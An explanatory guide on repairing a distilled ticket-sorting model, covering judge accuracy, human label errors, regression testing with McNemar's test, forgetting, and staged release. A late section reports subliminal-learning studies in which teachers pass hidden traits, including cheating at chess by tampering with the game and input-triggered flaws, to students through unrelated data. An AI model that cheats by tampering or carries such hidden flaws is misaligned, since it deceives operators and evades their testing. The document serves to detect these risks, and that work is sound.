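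Correcting a judge with too few human labels can also put models in the wrong order. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare six chatbots. Its raw verdicts gave the same ranking as people in 86% of trials, but correcting them with a tenth of the human labels reduced this to 46%. In trials that used 40% of the labels, correction raised the figure from 61% to 75%.

### What people and models miss

People are better than a reference model at noticing when an answer is plausible but wrong for its readers. *JuICE* (2026) tests this with stories, ideas and advice that models wrote for readers in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. In one example, a story uses the scent of jasmine to make an Indonesian city seem pleasant, although Indonesian readers associate the scent with funerals.

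The six best judge models found 36% to 72% of plain language mistakes but only 19% to 31% of cases where an answer left out essential cultural context. No model found more than 48% of the errors that people had marked. Giving one judge definitions and examples raised its detection rate from 34% to 39%, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 60% to 52%. An operator whose student model writes to customers in several countries should therefore have local readers review a sample of its replies, including some that the teacher accepted.

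The same dataset shows that people overlook many errors. Two people read each answer and marked an average of 2.26 errors, while the final dataset contains about 7.1 per answer. Even if that average is per reader and the two readers never marked the same error, models must have found more than a third of the errors that people later confirmed. *WhoSaidIt* describes a simple case. Annotators failed to label the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian, and a model caught the omission.

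Models also raise false alarms that most people would not. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports that models flagged stray formatting and treated rounded numbers as misleading. In the TikTok study, every version of the model labeller marked comments about border control as hostile more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points. Hakimi and colleagues suggest that words about borders, combined with a negative tone, triggered the label whatever the writer's view. If a teacher makes errors that follow a pattern like this, people can usually find the pattern by reading its false alarms one topic at a time.

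### Whether human labels are the truth

All these comparisons treat some set of human labels as correct, but there are good reasons to doubt those labels. *LLMs as Span Annotators* checked 108 errors that people had marked and judged only 45.3% of the marks fully correct, compared with 56.4% of those made by reasoning models. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 46 cases in which strong models disagreed with the dataset's labels and found many of the labels wrong.

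Sometimes errors come from the written instructions. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, examined two published sets of labelling rules and found gaps and contradictions in both. After they revised the rules, models made fewer such errors on new data. Hakimi and colleagues found that annotators rarely agreed when asked directly whether a comment was hostile to immigrants, so they split the task into whether it mentioned immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. The split improved both the annotators' labels and GPT-5.2's.

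An operator still needs human labels to measure the teacher's detection and false-alarm rates. If those labels are unreliable, the measured rates are too. In ticket sorting, the company also partly decides which queue is right. Someone responsible for the routing guide can settle a dispute by changing the rule, which a teacher has no authority to do.

Human labels can also improve with more work. In the TASTE study, Baig and colleagues raised agreement between researchers from 53% to 68% by having them discuss their differences and keeping only judgments they felt strongly about. In the TikTok study, an expert agreed with the crowd's majority label on 88.3% of comments overall and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous.

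Human labels need checking, just as a model's do. Suppose reviewers choose the wrong queue for 5% of tickets and the student errs on only 2%. Across 10,000 tickets, the reviewers would correctly reject about 190 of the student's 200 errors but wrongly reject about 490 correct answers. Only 28% of the answers they rejected would be wrong, and a student that copied all their labels would go from 200 errors to 500. Sending the 680 disputed tickets to a second reader would add only 7% to the work and remove most of the wrong rejections.

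## Testing the repaired student

The repaired ticket sorter should pass five tests before it replaces the old one. They run roughly from the least work to the most, so that a bad repair fails early.

1. Errors held out from the repair. The company kept back 170 of its 850 corrected tickets, and the repaired student should now sort most of them correctly.
2. New cases of the same kinds. These are new tickets about, for example, the misunderstood payment plan, including some that belong in other queues.
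3. Cases that the student used to get right, to check for regressions.
4. A fresh random sample of live tickets, which people label without seeing either version's answer.
5. A limited release, with the old student ready to take over again.

If the repaired student sorts 136 of the 170 held-out tickets correctly, it scores 80%. But all 170 come from errors that the teacher caught, so if the 150 errors it missed remain, the repair has removed only 68% of all the errors. The random sample in the fourth test contains both caught and missed errors in their natural proportions.

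For the second test, the new tickets should come from customers or from a person or model that didn't write the repair data. If the same model writes both, the student may pass by recognising that model's style.

People should confirm the answers to the 8,880 tickets that the teacher accepted before using them for the third test. The student originally sorted 150 of these tickets incorrectly, so a repaired student that now sorts one of them correctly would appear to have regressed. People have already confirmed the answers to the teacher's 270 false alarms, which make an especially useful test because a student that has learned the teacher's mistakes will fail on them.

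### Scores that overstate the gain

The repaired student will probably do best on the 680 tickets used in the repair, since it may have memorised them. If it gets 99% of those right and 80% of the held-out ones, the operator should report 80%.

Models that write text can answer the same question differently each time, which also distorts the test. Suppose the student gets a question wrong half the time, and the audit happened to record a wrong answer. The question goes into the error set, but even the unrepaired student has an even chance of getting it right on a second attempt. The operator should therefore rerun the old student on the error set and use that result as the baseline. *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains* (2026) describes a stricter method, which runs each version twice and ignores any question that either version got right once and wrong once.

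Scoring the repaired student with the same teacher also overstates the gain, since a student that copied the teacher would get a perfect score while still making 420 errors. The operator can't correct the score with the detection rate measured before the repair, because that rate falls afterward.

A held-out set becomes less trustworthy each time the operator uses it to choose between versions. In *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, a paper on a Tamil language model, Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026) record what each test set influenced, and treat a set as held out only if it guided neither the training data nor the choice of a version. One version stood out partly because a model judge had rated 57 of its 100 replies usable. When the same judge graded the same replies three more times, it accepted 46, 49 and 52.

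*NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) proposes that the final check on software-repair agents use tests the agents can't change, and that the agents not be given the result to use in further revisions. An operator can protect the fourth test in a similar way by drawing a new sample after each failed attempt.

### How accuracy can rise while customers see new errors

Suppose the repair raises the ticket sorter's accuracy from 90% to 93%, with these results on 10,000 tickets:

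| Kind of ticket | Tickets | Errors before | Fixed | New errors | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 2,000 | 600 | 520 | 20 | 100 |
| Technical faults | 3,000 | 150 | 30 | 330 | 450 |
| All others | 5,000 | 250 | 150 | 50 | 150 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 1,000 | 700 | 400 | 700 |

The student has learned to send too many tickets to billing. Customers with billing questions are much better off, but the error rate for technical faults has risen from 5% to 15%. In all, 400 customers whose tickets used to reach the right department now wait while someone redirects them. An operator who looked only at average accuracy would release this student, even though more than half of its remaining errors are new.

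### Counting fixes and regressions on paired cases

To find such changes, the operator runs both versions on the same tickets and counts the four possible outcomes. A random sample of 1,000 tickets from this example would give about these results:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 860 | 40 regressions |
| **Old version wrong** | 70 fixes | 30 |

The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test for paired results like these in 1947. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use it to check whether making a language model cheaper to run has also made it less accurate. With b regressions and c fixes, the test statistic is

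(c − b)² / (b + c) = (70 − 40)² / 110 = 8.2

If the repair had no effect on average accuracy, each of the 110 changes would be equally likely to be a fix or a regression, like heads and tails in a coin toss. The statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Kübler and colleagues recommend using the coin-toss probabilities directly, because they also work for small counts. The chance of at least 70 heads in 110 tosses is about 0.3%, so the improvement is very unlikely to be luck. Eight fixes and two regressions would be much weaker evidence, since ten tosses give at least eight heads about one time in 18.

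The formula doesn't count tickets that both versions sort correctly or both sort wrongly. When the versions choose the same queue, they are either both right or both wrong, so people only have to label the tickets on which the versions disagree. That might be about 115 of the 1,000, including a few that the versions send to different wrong queues. The other tickets need labels only if the operator also wants to measure each version's accuracy.

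Treating the two accuracy figures as if they came from separate samples overstates the uncertainty. In this example, it would widen the 95% interval around the three-point gain from ±2.0 points to ±2.4. The overstatement is larger when the versions rarely disagree. Kübler and colleagues calculate that for two models that are right about half the time and differ on 10% of cases, ignoring the pairing makes the uncertainty look 2.2 times as large as it is.

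McNemar's test only shows whether average accuracy has changed, and the harmful repair in this example passes it easily. The operator should also count fixes and regressions for each kind of ticket. Among the 300 or so technical faults in the sample, there would be about 3 fixes and 33 regressions. A split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in a million samples. But an operator who checks 20 kinds of ticket at the 5% level should expect about one false warning, and so should check any less extreme result on a second sample.

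### Regressions in updated language models

Researchers also call regressions "negative flips", the term used in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020). *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) reports that they are common when developers update language models, even after the slightest changes to training. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips when an update brought a smaller gain. Later rounds of repair, which have fewer errors left to fix, may therefore cause more regressions per fix than the first round.

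Regressions also occur between versions of leading commercial models. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions, repeating each question 50 times. They counted a question as reliably changed only if the success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, average accuracy on an instruction-following test rose by 1.9 points, but the newer model was reliably worse on 8.3% of the questions and reliably better on 11.3%.

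All nine comparisons in the study contained both kinds of change. Xu and Wu deliberately chose benchmarks with many questions that the models answer inconsistently, so the shares would probably be smaller in ordinary traffic, where most requests are easy.

Asking each question only once is a poor way to find these changes. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 on 2,000 questions, asking each question ten times. Llama 3.1 was 1.6 points more accurate overall, but it did reliably better on 11.0% of questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. A single run of each model missed 42% of the reliable changes, and 25% of the changes it showed were noise. Three runs per question would have given fairly stable results. A second comparison, between two Qwen models, gave weaker evidence, because shuffling the version labels could produce as many apparent regressions as Cacioli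 found.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that none of the signals it tested reliably predicts, across models and tasks, which answers an update will break. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reduces the damage by blending the old model's weights with those of the retrained one. In text classification, which is the ticket sorter's task, this cut negative flips by up to a factor of three and kept the gain in accuracy. The operator can try several blends without further training, but should choose among them using a different set of tickets from the one used for the final test.

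### Which training methods forget least

If the student does more than sort tickets, it can also lose abilities unrelated to the repair, so the third test should cover those too.

In 2025, the evidence seemed to favour training the student on text it writes itself. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful answers, with ordinary fine-tuning on answers from elsewhere. At the same accuracy on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved far more of the model's old abilities. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same and also attributed it to training on the model's own outputs.

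In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) then developed a version that doesn't need a reward. The teacher is a copy of the model given a correct example, and the student learns from it while writing its own answers. They reported higher accuracy on new tasks and much less forgetting than with ordinary fine-tuning.

In November 2026, Joshi, Srebro and Malach showed in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that much of the apparent advantage came from the training settings. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on three new tasks and tracked nine older abilities. The most important setting was the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. When they chose settings only for the highest chemistry score, the model gained 36.8 points in chemistry but lost an average of 8.5 points on the older abilities. Choosing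 settings to preserve the older abilities as well reduced that loss to 1.4 points, with a chemistry gain of 34.6 points.

Ordinary fine-tuning did about as well as self-distillation on chemistry and tool use when settings were chosen for both methods. On questions from the American bar exam, self-distillation was still clearly better, gaining 26.7 points and losing 5.4, while ordinary fine-tuning gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. Self-distillation also worked across a wider range of settings. A sensible operator would start with ordinary fine-tuning at a low learning rate and switch to self-distillation if old abilities still suffer.

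Testing a few of the old abilities can be enough. Joshi and colleagues reached the same settings by testing three of the nine abilities (general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests) as by testing all nine. But most of the loss was in tasks where the model had to write something, such as code, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable, so a multiple-choice test alone could miss much of the forgetting.

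An early warning during training would take even less effort. Joshi and colleagues tracked how far the weights moved and how the training loss changed, but neither distinguished the harmful runs from the others. *RL's Razor* proposes a more promising measure, the divergence between the old and new models' answers on the new task. This divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small controlled experiment and 71% in language models. For a repair, the operator would compare the old and new models' probabilities on the repair tickets and be suspicious of a run in which they differ unusually widely.

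The content of the repair data matters too. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixes some of the model's own earlier answers into each new round of training. In its hardest test, average performance on earlier tasks fell by 13.9 points without replay, by 2.3 with a 1% replay budget, and by 0.65 with a 10% budget. Replaying low-scoring answers was worse than replaying old training data, so the replayed answers have to be good.

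The source of the new answers can also affect forgetting. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Gemma student and a Qwen student both trained on answers from a Qwen model, and the Gemma student forgot across a much broader range of tasks. An operator could use a teacher from another family to find errors and have a model closer to the student write the corrections.

A repair set with only one kind of answer can eliminate a specific ability while the main test score improves. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model trained only on counterexamples to false theorems. Its score on a general mathematics test rose from 13% to 55%, but its recognition of true theorems fell to zero.

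### The Agaram repair round

The developers of Agaram tried to repair their chat model in October 2026 and published a detailed account of how the attempt failed. They had opened the model to the public for four days, and about two thirds of its replies in the first two days were failures. For example, it answered "hi" with a repetitive list of its own topics, and it said in Tamil that it couldn't speak Tamil.

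Kumaresan and colleagues wrote repair data for 17 kinds of conversation. Many examples contained one of the student's bad replies, the user's objection and a teacher model's correction, and the student trained only on the correction.

Before the full repair, the developers ran a short trial, having decided in advance that training on the repair data had to produce at least three more usable replies out of 100 than training on the old data alone. The gain was exactly 3.0, but two runs on the old data that differed only in their random seed were 8.5 points apart. The developers repeated the trial with three seeds, and this time training on the repair data scored 2.17 points lower than training on the old data alone.

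Their rule required them to stop there. But they had promised visitors that feedback would improve the model, so they revised the data and trained one more round with new conditions for release. These included getting at least 14 of 25 tool calls exactly right, as the old model had. None of the four versions they kept met the conditions, and each got only 12 calls right. A difference of two calls could be chance, but the chat scores did not justify overruling the result, since they ranged from 40.0 to 46.5, compared with 45.5 for the old model.

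The developers had also held back 108 messages from the public and compared the old and new replies to each. An automatic check flagged six failures by the old model and none by two of the repaired versions, but an AI assistant that read all 108 pairs found as many new failures as fixes. For example, two versions had started calling themselves "Sangam". No human raters repeated this reading, so its counts are approximate, but the result shows that an automatic check can miss new kinds of failure.

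An audit later found that the training software had rounded away most of the small updates, so only about 1% of the model's parameters had changed. Kumaresan and colleagues don't claim that this caused the failure. They eventually released a model retrained from the base on a different mix of data. On 100 prompts that they had kept hidden until they chose this model, a judge clearly preferred it to the preview model. Their plan also required it to beat a second earlier model, which it didn't clearly do. They released it anyway, and they list this and their other departures from the plan.

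### Traits that pass from teacher to student unseen

All the problems so far show up in the student's answers to ordinary tickets, but hidden traits inherited from the teacher may not. Cloud and colleagues reported this kind of inheritance in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
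2. A script removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A student built on the same base model trains on the remaining numbers without receiving the instruction about cats.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. In a smaller open model, Qwen2.5 7B, they found it for only four animals. The effect didn't occur when teacher and student had different base models, for example when GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model.

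More worrying traits can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher cheat at computer chess by tampering with the game, then trained students on number sequences it generated. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, against 10.9% for the original model. Students trained on numbers from teachers without this tendency cheated in at most 7.3% of games, so training on number sequences doesn't by itself cause cheating.

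In June 2026, Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. The effect was strongest when this set was medium-sized, and it disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation. In one test, a student named wolves 50% of the time with the same system prompt as in training, but 13% without one.

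*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers another explanation, that the student learns to shift its internal activity in a particular direction, and reports that this direction accounts for the effect across several LoRA settings. This account of how the student stores the trait is compatible with the earlier explanation of which kinds of training produce it.

It remains unclear whether training all the weights is safe in general. Dubiński and colleagues used LoRA for all their students, so their results don't contradict the argument by Nief and colleagues. The GPT results don't settle the question either, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works.

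Testing a student only for the teacher's own trait can miss the transfer. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers preferences for particular colours, animals and cities and measured how the students' preferences changed. In 678 of 900 evaluations, another trait gained more than the teacher's own. For instance, a teacher that preferred emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than for emerald. These were relative gains, so the trait that grew most wasn't necessarily the student's favourite.

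A teacher may also have a hidden flaw that appears only on certain inputs. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied what students inherit from such a teacher in three model families. Some students misbehaved on a wider range of inputs than their teacher, and others on a narrower range. Testing the teacher is therefore a poor substitute for testing the student.

The researchers also trained students without the teacher. In two of the three families, 150 bad examples among 3,000 were enough to teach one form of the flaw almost as fully as training with the teacher did. The flaw depended on the teacher only in the third family, which had the smallest student. The researchers trained all of these students' weights, so avoiding LoRA would not have protected the students.

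### Tests for hidden traits

Reading the repair data can't reveal a trait that passes through random numbers, but several other tests might:

- Ask the old and repaired students the same questions on subjects unrelated to the repair, and count the differences as in McNemar's test. Use the system prompt that the student will have in service, since the trait may not appear without it.
- Include related traits. If the worry is that the student has become too eager to please, also test whether it has started to flatter customers or hide bad news.
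- Train a control student on the same inputs with answers from another source. Dubiński and colleagues did this with a teacher that was good at counting letters. A student trained on its answers to unrelated questions improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at counting letters, while a control trained on the ordinary model's answers scored 26.6%.
- Inspect the change in the weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports identifying hidden traits from a student's LoRA update without access to the training data. This is a new method, so finding nothing would be weak evidence that the student is clean.

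A flaw that appears only on unusual inputs is harder to find, because a random sample of tickets may not contain any. Sumit and colleagues advise comparing the teacher and student on the same inputs, with a student trained without the teacher as a control. If the control has the flaw too, the operator should look for the cause in the data.

### How far a small repair is exposed

Subliminal learning seems unlikely in the ticket sorter's repair, although no study has established how small a training set must be to prevent it. The student trains on 680 corrected tickets, and each correction is a queue name that a person has confirmed, so the corrections probably carry little other information. The subliminal learning experiments typically used 10,000 or more answers that the teacher wrote freely, and the chess experiment used 100,000 number sequences. The sorter probably also has a different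 base model from its teacher.

Human labels don't remove the teacher's influence entirely, because the teacher still chooses which tickets go into the error set. Zhao and Zhong cite work in which traits passed through the selection of data alone. Adding old tickets and a random sample of human-labelled ones to the repair set would dilute this influence.

A model that writes replies to customers is more exposed, especially if it trains on thousands of full answers from a teacher with the same base model. Training on the teacher's probabilities can make the transfer stronger than training on its text. In one experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, a student learned part of an arbitrary numerical skill from the teacher's probabilities on unrelated text, but learned only the format of the answers when it trained on the text alone. An operator who needs only a verdict from the teacher can avoid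 most of this exposure by having people write the corrections.

For a small repair, visible mistakes are a greater danger than hidden signals. If the company had skipped adjudication, its error set of 1,120 tickets would have included 270 false alarms, more bad examples than there were in the experiment by Sumit and colleagues. If many of those false alarms followed one pattern, the student could learn it easily. Sumit and colleagues also cite evidence that the number of bad examples matters more than their share of the data, so adding thousands of good tickets may not help much.

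### Releasing the repaired student in stages

Offline tests can't show how customers, staff and other software will react to the new student. The operator can first run it silently alongside the old one. Both versions sort every live ticket, but only the old version's choices take effect, so the new version's mistakes harm nobody. People then label the tickets that the two versions sort differently. Running both adds little cost because the student needs little compute.

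The new version can then handle a small share of the traffic. Suppose the company receives 10,000 tickets a week and sends a random 5% to the repaired student that confuses technical faults with billing. About 20 customers would get a new error in the first week, compared with 400 if it handled every ticket. If the old version keeps running in the background on the same tickets, the company would find about 17 regressions and one or two fixes among the technical faults, which is ample reason to stop the rollout.

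The limited release can also reveal changes in format that break other software. When Xu and Wu compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 on following instructions, accuracy fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring but only 0.04 points when they ignored small differences in format. If the company's software accepts only the exact queue name "Billing", a student that starts writing "Billing team" fails even when it has picked the right queue.

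Customer ratings are a poor substitute for reading the outputs. During Agaram's public preview, visitors voted down nonsense but voted up fluent replies in incorrect Tamil. For the ticket sorter, it's better to count how often departments forward tickets and how often customers write again, and to have people read a random sample.

Before the release, the company should decide what would make it return to the old student, such as more regressions than fixes in any large queue. It also needs to keep everything the old student needs to run, including its weights, prompt, thresholds and correctors, and to practise switching back once. After a switch back, someone still has to find the tickets the new student misrouted and remove the new student's answers from any data collected for the next repair. To make this possible, the log must record which version sorted each ticket.
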